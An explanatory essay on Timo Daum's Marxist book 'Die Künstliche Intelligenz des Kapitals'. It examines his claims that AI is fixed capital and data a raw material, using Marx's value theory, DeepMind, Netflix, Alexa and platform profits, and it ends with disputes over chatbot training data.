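# Timo Daum's "Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals" (2019) and the idea of AI as capital

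## The book, its author and the terms it takes from Marx

*Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals* (2019), in English "The Artificial Intelligence of Capital", is a 192-page book by the German physicist and writer Timo Daum. It is a Marxist account of artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers, and it came out more than three years before ChatGPT. Its publisher, Edition Nautilus, is an independent house in Hamburg, founded in 1974. According to its *Foreign Rights Catalogue* (2021), it publishes fiction, political non-fiction, biographies and art books. A Korean house, East-Asia Publishing, has since bought the translation rights.

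Daum argues that AI belongs to the history of capitalist machinery, and that the important questions about it are therefore about property. In its notice of the Korean sale, *Timo Daum's »Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals« sold to Korea!*, Edition Nautilus describes algorithms and data as the means of production of an AI economy, and asks who owns and controls them. According to the notice, Daum tells the history of AI research and asks whether "intelligence" is the right word for software, how an algorithm can "learn", and whether anyone can still trace how it reached a conclusion. He then asks what happens to a society when large private firms make their money with AI, and when an authoritarian state such as China invests in it heavily.

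Daum had argued much of this a few months earlier in *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2018) ("Crystal Ball of Artificial Intelligence"), an essay for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the German party Die Linke. The essay presents AI as the latest innovation of "digital capitalism", which the big internet firms use to extend their dominance and secure their business model. Daum openly addresses it to the political left, which he thinks should be paying attention.

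### Daum's earlier books

Daum teaches online media and the digital economy at university level. He has also been a guest researcher on a digital mobility project at the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin, according to a short biography from the publisher oekom. He became known with *Das Kapital sind wir* ("We Are Capital"), which Edition Nautilus published in 2017. A reviewer in the library journal BuB (2019) counted it among a small boom of books that criticise digitalisation without rejecting the technology, and named the British journalist Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* as the book that first drew attention to the trend.

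Daum disagrees with Mason on the main point, which is whether capitalism is ending. The introduction to *Das Kapital sind wir*, which bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, has put online, reviews a century of predictions that capitalism was about to collapse, from Karl Kautsky and Rosa Luxemburg to the 1990s, and notes that all of them failed. Daum also rejects the view of Mason and the American writer Jeremy Rifkin that capitalism will gradually give way to an information society. He sees digital capitalism as a new phase, comparable to the Manchester capitalism of the early cotton mills or to Henry Ford's mass production, in which capitalism intensifies. Its main business is now organising access to knowledge and information rather than making goods in factories and selling them.

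Daum was already developing the 2019 book's ideas in 2017. The introduction to his book of that year describes algorithms as the decisive means of production and data as the central raw material. One section is titled "Algorithms that keep learning". A late chapter, "General intellect – the transformation of knowledge into capital", takes its name from Marx and ends with the question of whether the result is still capitalism.

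In May 2018 *Das Kapital sind wir* won the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's annual prize for a political book, worth 10,000 euros, from a field of 187 submissions. The foundation is close to Germany's Social Democrats, and its record of the ceremony, *Das politische Buch 2018* (2018), includes the jury's reasons. The jury wrote that capital now grows not only through industrial production but also through control over data and the use of algorithms to exploit it. The data comes from "prosumers" in social networks, people who both produce and consume. In her speech that evening, Katarina Barley, then justice minister, credited Daum with inventing the word, but the American futurist Alvin Toffler was using it in 1980. The jury praised Daum for describing the dangers soberly, for warning about a concentration of power that escapes democratic control, for adding ideas about how a society less attached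 to the work ethic could use the same technology, and especially for making the book easy to follow. Barley agreed with most of it but not with the idea that work is running out. She pointed out that people had made the same forecast in every industrial revolution and that it had never come true.

In 2018, the year before the AI book, Daum wrote *Das Auto im digitalen Kapitalismus* ("The Car in Digital Capitalism") for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, and oekom also published it. Its table of contents includes Tesla, described in a heading as a digital company that also builds cars, Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless vehicles, and the Chinese market. Daum then contributed a chapter to the collection *Marx und die Roboter* (2019), later published in English as *Marx and the Robots*. Its editors, Butollo and Nuss, placed the chapter in a part that critically examines platform capitalism.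 The chapter's title, "Artificial intelligence as the last machine, for now, of digital capital", comes close to summarizing Daum's position.

### Capital, machines and surplus value

Anyone who calls AI a machine of capital is making a claim about where profit comes from. Marx's theory of profit divides what an owner spends into two parts.

If a cotton mill owner pays £10,000 for spinning machines that last 2,500 working days, £4 of their price goes into each day's yarn. The day's cotton costs another £50. Marx called spending on machines and materials constant capital because its value, here £54 a day, reappears in the value of the yarn without growing. The machines are also fixed capital because they pass on their value gradually over years, whereas the cotton is used up in a day.

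The owner also pays ten spinners £2 each. These £20 are variable capital, and here the sum does grow. Suppose the spinners add £40 of new value in a ten-hour day. In the first five hours they make up their own wages. In the other five they work for the owner, and the £20 they add in that time is surplus value, which Marx took to be the source of all profit. With *c* for constant capital, *v* for variable capital and *s* for surplus value, the day's yarn is worth

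*c* + *v* + *s* = 54 + 20 + 20 = £94,

against an outlay of £74.

If the owner buys better machines and dismisses five of the spinners, the mill may produce more yarn than before, but by Marx's accounting the remaining five add only £20 a day, of which £10 is surplus. The owner can still gain for a while, because the other mills have not modernised and the price of yarn still reflects their higher costs. The advantage disappears once they catch up. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject this accounting and treat machines as productive in their own right, so conclusions that depend on Marx's premise will not persuade readers who do not share it.

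In its notice, Edition Nautilus asks what follows "if robots create surplus value". In Marx's scheme they cannot, because a robot, however clever, is constant capital. Either the phrase departs from Marx on the most important point, or it is loose and means that robots help their owners collect surplus value that people have produced somewhere.

Daum's comparisons lead to the same difficulty. In his speech at the 2018 prize ceremony he called platforms the factories of the 21st century, algorithms their assembly lines and data the raw material. In a factory the assembly line is fixed capital, the raw material is the rest of the constant capital, and neither adds any surplus value. The 2018 essay does not use the terms constant, fixed or variable capital, so this classification is an inference from the comparisons, but it is hard to see an alternative. Daum also remarks in the essay that the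 big data companies earn many times more revenue and profit per employee than traditional firms do. If profit comes from labour, either people they don't employ must be doing the work, or the profit must be something other than surplus value from their own production.

The remaining term, general intellect, comes from notebooks that Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. He used the English term in a German text. It means a society's accumulated knowledge once it has been built into machinery. For example, a hand spinner knew how to draw out and twist a thread. The self-acting spinning machines of the 19th century did this with gears and carriages, while a worker watched and tied broken threads. The knowledge built into these machines came from generations of spinners, mechanics and mathematicians, but it belonged to whoever had bought the machine.

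Daum uses "general intellect" more widely than Marx. In the prize speech it means the general knowledge "that we all create together", which Google and Facebook have found a way to privatise, license and profit from while giving everyone free access to it. In the essay it includes the best scientists, the most advanced neural networks and the largest collections of data in the world, and he complains that they are used chiefly to find out what people will buy next. Marx's general intellect was knowledge inside a machine, and Daum extends it to what people write and look up, before any machine has made use of it. This allows him to treat ordinary users as contributors to capital, but a stricter Marxist would want him to justify the extension.

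### What Daum means by a platform

In computing, a platform is a programmable base on which other people can build and run software, but the word later came to mean a kind of company as well. Daum takes his definition from Sascha Lobo, a German columnist who wrote in *Spiegel Online* in 2014 that platforms control access to a whole line of business and the processes within it. Such a company makes the rules of its market instead of trying to be the best competitor in it. Daum draws three features from Lobo's description: mediation, monopoly and earning from the activity of others.

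Mediation means that the company stands between people who want something from each other. The early web was supposed to get rid of middlemen, but Lobo concluded that they are more powerful than ever and merely disguised as platforms. Daum cites the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who observed that companies could use the word "platform" to present themselves to users as an open field, to advertisers as a wide one and to regulators as a neutral channel. In disputes over labour law or data protection, Google and Facebook still insist that they only pass things along.

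A network becomes more useful to each member as others join, so the largest one tends to keep growing. This network effect leads to monopoly. Free services speed this up, and a company with several lines of business can use income from some to fund the free ones. Daum therefore dislikes the image of a flat, open surface that the word "platform" suggests. He prefers to compare these sites to the covered shopping arcades that the critic Walter Benjamin wrote about, which look like public streets but are private property.

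Daum goes further than his source, Lobo, on the third feature. Lobo had said that platforms earn money by enabling third parties to earn money, which describes a shop on Amazon or a driver on Uber. Daum speaks of exploiting the activity of third parties, which also covers someone who posts holiday photographs on Facebook and earns nothing.

In his prize speech, Daum also adapts Marx to describe those who do earn something. Marx had called the wage worker "doubly free": free from serfdom, and also free of any property to live on, and so obliged to take a job. Daum sees the Uber driver and the self-employed click worker, who does small paid tasks online, as doubly free entrepreneurs. They make their own business decisions, and they own no means of production apart from their own abilities. This is not quite right for Uber drivers, who usually supply the car, but they do not own the software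 that assigns the rides or the data it runs on, which is enough for Daum's argument.

### What AI could do in 2018

The essay specifies that it uses "AI" to mean machine learning, as the term nearly always did by 2018. Older research had tried to build thinking, human-like machines or to reproduce intelligent behaviour. In machine learning, a programmer fits a statistical model to examples of a task instead of writing out the rules for it. To train a model to recognise faces, for example, the programmer gives it many photographs labelled with the right names. A procedure measures the error in the model's output and adjusts its internal numbers slightly, and after many rounds the outputs become good. Deep learning does this with artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations loosely modelled on the brain. Daum attributes its success at the time to decades of preparatory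 research and faster computers, which had made the methods work well, and to the enormous amounts of training data that digital life was producing.

The results were already in ordinary use. An iPhone owner could tap on a person in a photograph and get a slideshow of every other picture of that person. This kind of recognition worked even on blurred or cropped pictures that were ten years old. Netflix recommended films, and Siri and Alexa answered spoken requests. AlphaGo, a neural network from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had beaten the best Go player in the world. Waymo began a commercial taxi service with self-driving cars in December 2018, the month Daum finished the essay, though a human safety driver still sat behind the wheel. In Germany, the political journal APuZ (2018) introduced an article on the subject with the statement that machines were learning to speak, see and read, and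 would soon change every area of life.

Daum also lists chatbots among the products then reaching the mass market, but they could not write an essay or a computer program on request, as ChatGPT could when it appeared in November 2022. He borrows the AI researcher Pat Langley's description of the systems of the time as idiots savants, gifted at one thing and useless at anything else. AlphaGo, for example, could not sort photographs. Each new task needed its own model and a large supply of suitable training data, and in 2018 the platform companies had the most data.

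## Google and DeepMind: machine learning as fixed capital

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, few people had heard of the British company. That changed when its program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player. What interested Daum more was the use Google made of the company afterwards. The 2018 essay lists data analysis, user interfaces, the control of robots and software for self-driving cars as areas where DeepMind's results had become important to its parent. DeepMind's know-how had reached the core of Google's money-making machinery, he writes, and he puts the recipe in a formula:

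many data + AI algorithms = profitable business models

In 2016 DeepMind reported that it had trained neural networks on sensor readings from Google's data centres, and that the settings they recommended for the cooling equipment cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. This let Google deliver the same searches and advertisements at a lower cost, much as a more efficient steam engine let a mill owner produce the same cloth for less.

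When Google bought DeepMind, it took on researchers, whose salaries are variable capital in Marx's terms, and acquired the programs they had written, which are fixed capital. Researchers can resign and take their know-how to a competitor, but once that know-how is in a trained model, Google owns it and can use it without them. Daum suggests that DeepMind could become an "algorithm factory" for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the image fits because the researchers' labour produces machines. He is more cautious about profit, saying only that the industry's biggest firms hoped AI would earn a lot of money.

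### The assembly line

Daum compares AI to the assembly line, which in his view both rationalised work and gave the owner power over the workforce. At Henry Ford's Highland Park factory in 1913, assembling a chassis took about twelve and a half hours of labour. A year later, with a moving line carrying the chassis past the workers, it took about an hour and a half. The line also set the pace of work. A foreman no longer had to urge anyone on, because a worker who fell behind visibly held up the next one.

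Software now does something similar in warehouses and taxis. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of a book discussed below, robots cut the time Amazon needs to process an order by a fifth, while pressure on warehouse workers increased. The review also notes that Uber took on more than 50,000 drivers a month in 2014 and 2015, far more than human managers could have supervised. The philosopher of science Matteo Pasquinelli describes such systems as the gradual automation of older techniques for controlling workers. In *Theorien der Automatisierung von der industriellen Fabrik bis zu KI-Plattformen* (2024), he adds that drivers and couriers keep finding ways to trick the software, which forces the platforms to change it.

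Marx had expected machinery to have this effect. In a passage quoted in *Marx’s technosphere and the AI powered transition to postcapitalism* (2026), he wrote that in an automatic system of machines the workers become "merely its conscious linkages". Daum's comparison is stronger for people who work under AI systems than for people who only use them. Marx's description fits an Uber driver following the app's directions fairly well, but it fits someone typing a question into Google much less, since that person has no shift to finish and can close the page.

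The essay's closest term to fixed capital is *Anlagevermögen*, the accounting term for a company's long-lived assets, and it appears only in a remark that the platform companies have little of it. "AI is fixed capital" is therefore an interpretation of Daum, but the comparison with the assembly line supports it. The essay also approvingly quotes the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff, who calls machine learning an extremely expensive and exclusive "means of production". The interpretation is useful because Marx wrote a good deal about how fixed capital loses its value.

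### How a model loses its value

A hypothetical company spends $120 million training a model and expects it to answer 12 billion queries before it is out of date. Each answer then carries one cent of the training cost, just as each day's yarn in the cotton mill carried £4 of the price of the spinning machines. After 3 billion queries, the company has recovered $30 million and has $90 million left to recover.

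Now a rival finds a way to train an equally good model for $40 million. For Marx, a machine is worth the labour it would take to replace it today, whatever its owner paid. Over 12 billion queries, $40 million comes to a third of a cent per query. The old model's remaining 9 billion queries can therefore pass on only $30 million of value. The other $60 million is lost, although the model works as well as before.

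Marx called this "moral depreciation", to distinguish it from physical wear. He thought it explained why mill owners ran new machines day and night. The sooner a machine paid for itself, the less its owner would lose when a cheaper one appeared. The owner of a new AI model has the same reason to run as many paid queries as possible in its first months.

Unlike a spinning machine, which wears out with use and rusts when idle, a trained model is a file of numbers that doesn't deteriorate. The processors that run it do wear out, but the model itself can lose value only in Marx's second way, when something better or cheaper comes along. The figure of 12 billion queries was therefore only the company's guess about how soon that would happen.

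The hypothetical fall in cost is plausible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. At the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3, a model of at least similar ability, had cost $5.6 million. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because DeepSeek's leaves out the research and earlier failed attempts, but anyone still trying to recover the cost of a 2023 model had reason to worry. Daum's emphasis on platform monopolies matters here because a monopoly slows depreciation. Its customers can't easily leave, so it can go on charging the old price for a while and has more time to recover its costs.

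### Data centres and OpenAI's losses

Daum's remark that the platforms have modest fixed assets did not fit Alphabet well even in 2018, and it fits less well now. He wanted to explain how these companies could be so profitable with so little on the balance sheet, and he followed the theorist Nick Srnicek, who attributed their high stock-market value to their data and large user base. Alphabet's annual report for 2018 shows about $60 billion of property and equipment, roughly a quarter of its total assets. The company spent about $25 billion on property and equipment that year and about $91 billion in 2025, by then mostly on servers and data centres.

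This error doesn't weaken Daum's larger argument. If AI is the machinery of digital capitalism, its owners should accumulate a lot of machinery, and they have. The costs also favour companies that are already rich, which Marx would have called the concentration of capital.

OpenAI has no large older business to pay for its machinery. According to The Information, it took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and made an operating loss of $7.8 billion. Daum observed that Tesla had lost money until shortly before he wrote his essay, as had Amazon in its international business, and he attributed this to a phase of expansion in which market share counts for more than profit. The same may turn out to be true of OpenAI, but it has to earn back the cost of each model before a rival devalues it, and then pay for the next one. OpenAI had the data and the algorithms in the formula, but in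 2025 it did not yet have the profitable business model they are supposed to equal.

### Google's lead

Daum judged that DeepMind's know-how and Google's data collections, the largest in the world, made the alliance unbeatable, or "uncatchable for years to come", a phrase he put in quotation marks, citing a 2016 article in The Economist. Four years after the essay, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures cited in *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review of the chatbot's first three years by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien* (2025) describes a race among technology companies to build the most powerful language models, which suggests that no company had an unbeatable lead. By 2026 Google was one of the leaders, alongside OpenAI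 and Anthropic.

Both ingredients of the formula turned out to be easier to obtain than Daum assumed. Google's own researchers had published the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and anyone could build one. The training text came largely from the public web, so a newcomer did not need Google's private records of searches and clicks. Much of the relevant knowledge, which Marx called the general intellect, had not yet been absorbed into machinery.

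The essay also predicts, more broadly, that the big digital corporations of Silicon Valley and China will be the gatekeepers of AI. This has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic are new companies that overtook Google in chatbots, but they depend heavily on money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### From "learned idiots" to general models

Daum's judgement that AI systems were idiots savants (his German term means "learned idiots") was accurate in 2018. It was no longer accurate by January 2024, when the German Marxist publisher GegenStandpunkt was still describing AI programs as extremely narrow, able to do only what suited their training data.

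By then it was already wrong about the best-known systems. The same model could translate a letter, find a mistake in a program and describe a photograph. In 2026 such models also work as agents, planning and carrying out a series of steps on their own, and they finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, some of them odd, but they are useful for more than one task. Pasquinelli had recognised the change by 2024, when he described current AI as a general system that can imitate the most varied kinds of manual, mental and visual work, whereas each earlier machine had imitated one particular job.

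This correction matters more to the fixed-capital reading than the other two do. A spinning machine competes with spinners, whereas a general model competes with translators this year and accountants the next, without its owner having to build a new machine. That flexibility used to distinguish workers from equipment, so some Marxists have asked whether a sufficiently general AI would still count as equipment.

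### Can a machine create value?

Most people who run a business would find the question odd. They see profit as revenue minus expenses, so if a new machine raises the difference, the machine has made a profit. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concedes that Marx's claim that profit comes from human labour alone at first looks absurd next to this view.

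The claim has a drastic consequence, which is the subject of Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Marx's rate of profit is the surplus value divided by everything the owner has laid out:

*s* / (*c* + *v*)

In the cotton mill, the surplus was £20 on an outlay of £74, a rate of 27 per cent. Each of the ten spinners added £4 of new value a day. If the owner automates until only one spinner is left, and that spinner works for nothing, the surplus is at most £4 on an outlay of at least £54, or about 7 per cent. Harder exploitation can't raise the rate, because there are no other workers to exploit. Without the last spinner the rate is zero, and Jacobin concludes that capitalism would end there, since nobody invests for no return.

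Marx argued that only labour produces surplus value, but he also explained how a company as highly automated as Google can be very profitable. Suppose two companies each invest 100. A software company spends 90 on machines and 10 on wages, while a cleaning company spends 10 on machines and 90 on wages. If the workers in both produce as much surplus as they receive in wages, the software company produces a surplus of 10 and the cleaning company 90. Investors then move their money into cleaning, which lowers prices there and raises them in software until each company earns 50, so 40 of the software company's profit comes from surplus that the cleaners produced.

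Economists have argued for more than a century about whether this arithmetic can be made consistent. If it can, a single company may automate almost completely and still do well, as long as enough people are working elsewhere. George Caffentzis, whom *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* cites, thinks this happens in practice, and that more machinery in one sector goes with more labour-intensive work in another. Jacobin's conclusion would then apply only to a fully automated economy.

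In *Inhuman Power*, published the same year as Daum's book, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) questioned the premise. As *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* recounts their argument, Marx treated labour as exclusively human because people plan, imagine and can turn to almost any task, whereas he counted a working animal as equipment. A narrow AI is like the animal. An artificial general intelligence, which could apply what it learned in one field to another, would have much of what Marx thought special about people, so it would be arbitrary to deny that it performed labour.

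To create value, however, an AI would have to not only work but also be in the position of Marx's "doubly free" worker. It would need to be a legal person that sold its own labour and paid for its electricity and computing power out of its wages. Only then would it change from fixed into variable capital.

This is a better test than asking how clever a machine is. The agents of 2026 may be general enough to pass the first part, but they clearly fail the test as a whole, because OpenAI owns its agents and keeps what customers pay for them, and no agent can quit and go to work for Google. Their economic position is that of a plough horse. A reader who accepts Marx's theory can therefore go on calling AI fixed capital, even though AI systems are no longer learned idiots.

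### Where the machine gets its design

Pasquinelli thinks that Marxists who look only at value miss how machines come about. In what he calls value theories of automation, technology develops by its own logic, and capital then selects whatever suits it. Daum's account of DeepMind closely fits this pattern, since a laboratory develops learning programs and Google then buys the laboratory and uses the results.

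Pasquinelli prefers to start with the division of labour, an approach he traces to Adam Smith and the English inventor Charles Babbage. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. He split the work so that a few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned these into simple steps, and dozens of people with little training only added and subtracted. Babbage saw that a machine could take over the last group's work and designed his Difference Engine to do it, so the design of the machine followed from the way the workers had been organised.

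In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) extends this to AI. People break their work into small tasks and leave records of them, the model learns the patterns, and the company sells the same tasks back. Pasquinelli's account explains language models better than Daum's formula does, because it covers where the algorithm's abilities come from. It explains AlphaGo less well, because the program learned partly from games against itself, and no division of labour among Go players accounts for the moves it found there.

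### The end of wage labour

Philipp Humm argues in *KI als das Ende der Lohnarbeit?* ("AI as the End of Wage Labour?"), a 2026 essay in the German political monthly Blätter, that if general models can do most intellectual work, most people may no longer make their living from wages. He thinks modern AI makes Marx's general intellect real and that production can potentially grow without human labour. The claim about the general intellect is plausible. In 1990 the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno objected that the general intellect went far beyond the knowledge built into machines and included the knowledge that shapes how people communicate, but language models have since absorbed much of that too.

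Humm and Jacobin start from the same prospect but expect different crises. Jacobin argues that profits disappear. Humm expects the system to keep producing output and returns, with almost uncanny efficiency by its own standards, but to lose the ability to give people a place in society through a job. He fears that civilisation will decay unless a radical democratic reform prevents it. In strict Marxist terms, Humm would have to explain where the returns would come from without workers.

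Pasquinelli doubts that jobs will disappear. He thinks AI automates small tasks but leaves people to combine the results, so workers have more to do and less security. He expects underemployment, with people stringing together bits of badly paid work. In the 2025 lecture he adds that some already have to buy access to AI to do their jobs, and so pay for the automation of their own work. The Canadian writer Naomi Klein, whom Humanistische Union's *Das Recht auf Faulheit im Lichte künstlicher Intelligenz* quotes, is closer to Humm on job losses but does not expect them to bring liberation. She wrote in 2023 that under capitalism, people whose tasks a machine takes over face ruin rather than becoming philosophers and artists.

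Daum writes of the future of work "or" its growing insecurity, without deciding between them. In the model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Pasquinelli discusses, the outcome depends on several effects of automation. Machines displace workers from existing tasks, but they also make products cheaper, which raises demand, and create new tasks for which employers need people. In earlier waves of automation, the new tasks eventually made up for the lost ones. Humm's prediction holds only if AI can do the new tasks too this time, and a general model is the first machine for which that is reasonable to assume.

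## Netflix, voice assistants and chatbots: data as raw material and users as workers

In Daum's account, data is the raw material of AI. He compares the data people leave on platforms to iron ore. Algorithms refine this data into predictions of what somebody will watch, click on or buy. Platforms keep redesigning their services to get more data out of their users. Daum calls this "data extractivism", a term he borrows from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov.

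In *Capital*, Marx argues that ore becomes a raw material only once miners have dug it out, so every raw material contains somebody's labour. Daum's comparison therefore raises the question of whose labour turns data into a raw material. It could be that of the users who click, the engineers whose software records the clicks, or the people who sort the records afterwards.

Data also differ from raw material in that they can be reused. A smelter can use a tonne of ore only once, but a record of what someone watched last night can help train many models. Sevignani (2026), in *Zur (Re-)Artikulation des Kapitalismus durch digitale Regulationstechnologien*, notes that companies can sell or rent out information many times, at almost no cost per extra copy. In Marx's accounting, the £50 of cotton in the mill goes entirely into one day's yarn. If a company spends $10 million collecting data and trains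 ten models on them, each model carries $1 million of the cost. Data pass on their cost bit by bit, as a machine does, so they are more like fixed capital than cotton or ore.

Unlike a mining company, which gives up the ore it sells, a data company can sell its data and still keep them. But anyone who gets a copy can do the same, so the owner also has to worry about copying, and only secrecy, contracts or the law keep the price up.

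### Netflix and the 80 per cent

Daum's main example of prediction is Netflix. He reports that the service recommends 80 per cent of what its users watch, and concludes that in four cases out of five it can predict what we will watch before we know ourselves. His sources are a 2017 article in Wired and a marketing blog.

The figure is sound. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, two Netflix executives, wrote in 2015 that the recommendation system influenced what people chose for about 80 per cent of the hours they streamed, and that the other 20 per cent came from search. But this measures how viewers find a title. The system fills almost the whole home page, so anyone who picks something there instead of searching counts towards the 80 per cent.

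A service could show each subscriber 40 films drawn at random. If subscribers searched for a particular film one time in five and otherwise took one of the 40, then 80 per cent of viewing would come from recommendations, although the service had predicted nothing. Netflix's own page was much bigger, typically with about 40 rows of up to 75 titles each, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt.

Recommendations also influence what viewers choose. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that a typical viewer loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, so a film near the top has a large advantage whatever the viewer's taste. Sevignani argues more generally that software that recognises and predicts patterns in behaviour can also produce them, because people act on the forecasts it shows them.

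Separating prediction from influence requires knowing what people would have watched if Netflix had shown them something else. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated this in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), using chance variation in what Netflix displayed. They calculated that recommending titles by general popularity instead would reduce viewing by 12 per cent. Most of the benefit of recommendations came from matching titles to viewers rather than from simply displaying them. So Netflix does know something about its viewers' tastes, but that falls far short of predicting four out of five of their choices.

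Daum slightly misdescribes two other figures. He writes that Netflix sorts its content into 2,000 categories and logs the habits of 250 million accounts. The Wired article describes a couple of thousand groups of viewers with similar tastes, and 250 million profiles, several of which can belong to one household. Netflix had about 139 million paying subscribers at the end of 2018. The article also mentions staff and freelancers who watch every minute of every programme and tag it. Daum leaves them out, although a Marxist looking for the source of profit would normally start with the paid workers.

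### Behavioural surplus

Netflix is a poor example of the theory that Daum takes from Shoshana Zuboff. In that theory, companies turn human experience into data and use some of the data to improve their products. They process the rest, which Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, into "prediction products" about what people will do now, soon or later, and trade these on a market for future behaviour. Netflix carried no advertising in 2018, and it used its predictions to keep subscribers from cancelling rather than selling them.

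Search advertising is a better example. Suppose a shoe shop offers Google €2 per click on its advert and a travel agency offers €1. If Google expects one in a hundred people to click on the shoe advert and three in a hundred to click on the travel advert, it earns an average of 2 cents each time it shows the first and 3 cents each time it shows the second, so the lower bidder gets the space. The real auction is more complicated, but this is roughly how better predictions earn Google money, even though it sells clicks rather than the predictions themselves.

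Daum links Zuboff's term to Marx, suggesting that users produce surplus behaviour just as workers perform surplus labour. Zuboff did not mean it that way. Till (2024), in a review of a book discussed below, points out that Zuboff refuses to call online activity labour and treats it as raw material. For the same reason, Fuchs (2023) complains in *Anmerkungen zum Begriff des digitalen Kapitalismus* that labour plays only a minor part in Zuboff's theory. If behaviour is raw material, users are its source, not the workers who extract it. Daum describes users both as workers and as a source of raw material, without choosing between the two.

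### The voice assistant

Daum comes closest to combining them when he discusses voice assistants. Here he follows the researchers Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, who in 2018 traced the materials and human labour behind an Amazon Echo, the speaker that houses Alexa. They think the Echo's owner has several economic roles at once, a combination they consider entirely new.

Someone who buys an Echo is a customer. When the owner asks it for a song, the recorded request can serve as training data, which makes the owner a resource. If Alexa plays the wrong song and the owner repeats the request more clearly, the owner has done unpaid work by reporting an error and supplying the correction. The choice of music can also go into a profile that helps Amazon sell advertising, and in that sense the owner is a product.

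Daum's description is good, but users' unpaid work was not enough to run the system. In April 2019, a month after his book came out, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to Alexa recordings, transcribing them and adding notes. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 recordings in a nine-hour shift.

The free data did not make the business profitable either. According to The Wall Street Journal, Amazon's devices division, which includes the Echo, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Many owners used Alexa for free services such as timers and weather reports, and bought little through it. Amazon had customers who supplied data and unpaid work, but it did not have enough to sell them. In 2025 it introduced a new version of Alexa built on language models, which costs $20 a month for people without an Amazon Prime membership.

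### Where the profit comes from

Facebook, unlike Alexa, has made a great deal of money from its users. In 2018 it had a net profit of $22 billion and 2.3 billion monthly users, or about $9.50 per user. For someone who spent half an hour a day on the site, that is about five cents an hour.

Fuchs thinks this profit comes from exploiting users. Facebook's and Google's server farms would be useless without people who search, click, comment and upload, and he regards this activity as digital labour. Marx measured exploitation by dividing surplus value by wages (*s*/*v*). Users are paid no wage, so their rate of exploitation is infinite, as Fuchs has accepted in earlier work. Yet this infinite rate yields only five cents an hour, which suggests that the formula does not suit people who aren't employed.

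Sachenbacher, in *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle*, rejects the idea on Marxist grounds. Users can't produce surplus value for the platform because they have no wage relation with it. They use a service, and the platform's profit is a redistributed share of existing value. When a shoe manufacturer advertises on Facebook, for example, it pays out of the surplus its own workers produced. This seems the better reading of Marx, but it doesn't explain why the manufacturer pays so much.

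One explanation is rent. Kean Birch and D. T. Cochrane, in an essay summarised in Peetz's *Kapitalismus, digital* (2024), describe how the big technology companies build "ecosystems" of connected services and use them to collect digital rents. For years, for example, Apple took up to 30 per cent of what many developers earned in its App Store, and developers paid because they had hardly any other way to reach iPhone owners.

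The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer is more interested in why businesses want the platforms' help. *Digital Capitalism and Distributive Forces* (Pfeiffer, 2022) argues that advanced capitalism can produce more than it can sell, and that digital technology is successful because it helps with selling. Pfeiffer calls the means of selling "distributive forces", which include advertising and marketing, transport and warehousing, and control and prediction. In Pfeiffer's view, unlimited data as a raw material may play a part, but it does not explain why there is such demand for what companies make from it.

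Till uses container ships to illustrate the problem. They are economical only when full, so factories produce enough to fill them whether or not customers have asked for that much. Someone then has to find buyers. Amazon is Pfeiffer's model company because it quickly finds buyers for goods made elsewhere. Speed is also valuable because unsold stock ties up money. The cotton mill spends £74 on each day's yarn. If the yarn takes 30 days to sell, the owner has £2,220 tied up in stock, and if it takes 10 days, only £740. The owner can use the difference to produce more, and would gladly pay part of it to whoever found the buyers.

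Prediction can also change what people can buy. In one of Pfeiffer's examples, a car maker's software calculates that hardly anyone orders pale yellow paint with purple leather. Stocking them then looks like an avoidable cost, and the few customers who want that car have trouble getting it.

Apple provided a rough test of these theories in 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask iPhone owners for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Many refused, which made advertisements sold by Facebook's parent company, Meta, harder to aim and measure. Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. This supports Pfeiffer, since the advertisers had evidently been paying for help in finding buyers. It also supports the rent theory, because Apple could cause the loss just by controlling access to the phone. The loss is harder to explain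 if the profit comes from the amount of labour users put in, since they could scroll and comment as much as before.

### What chatbots learn from

Daum's chain begins with what users do on a platform, but chatbots learned mainly from published material, including books, computer code and the public web. Meta, for example, trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, from publicly available sources.

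Prediction also means something different for language models. A model calculates which token is likely to come next, and by repeating this it produces a letter or a program. The product is the predicted text, not a forecast of what a consumer will do.

Text can be copied, so rival companies could train on the same books, and the authors sued. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In November a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT could reproduce well-known song lyrics, and the court considered the lyrics stored in the model to be copies.

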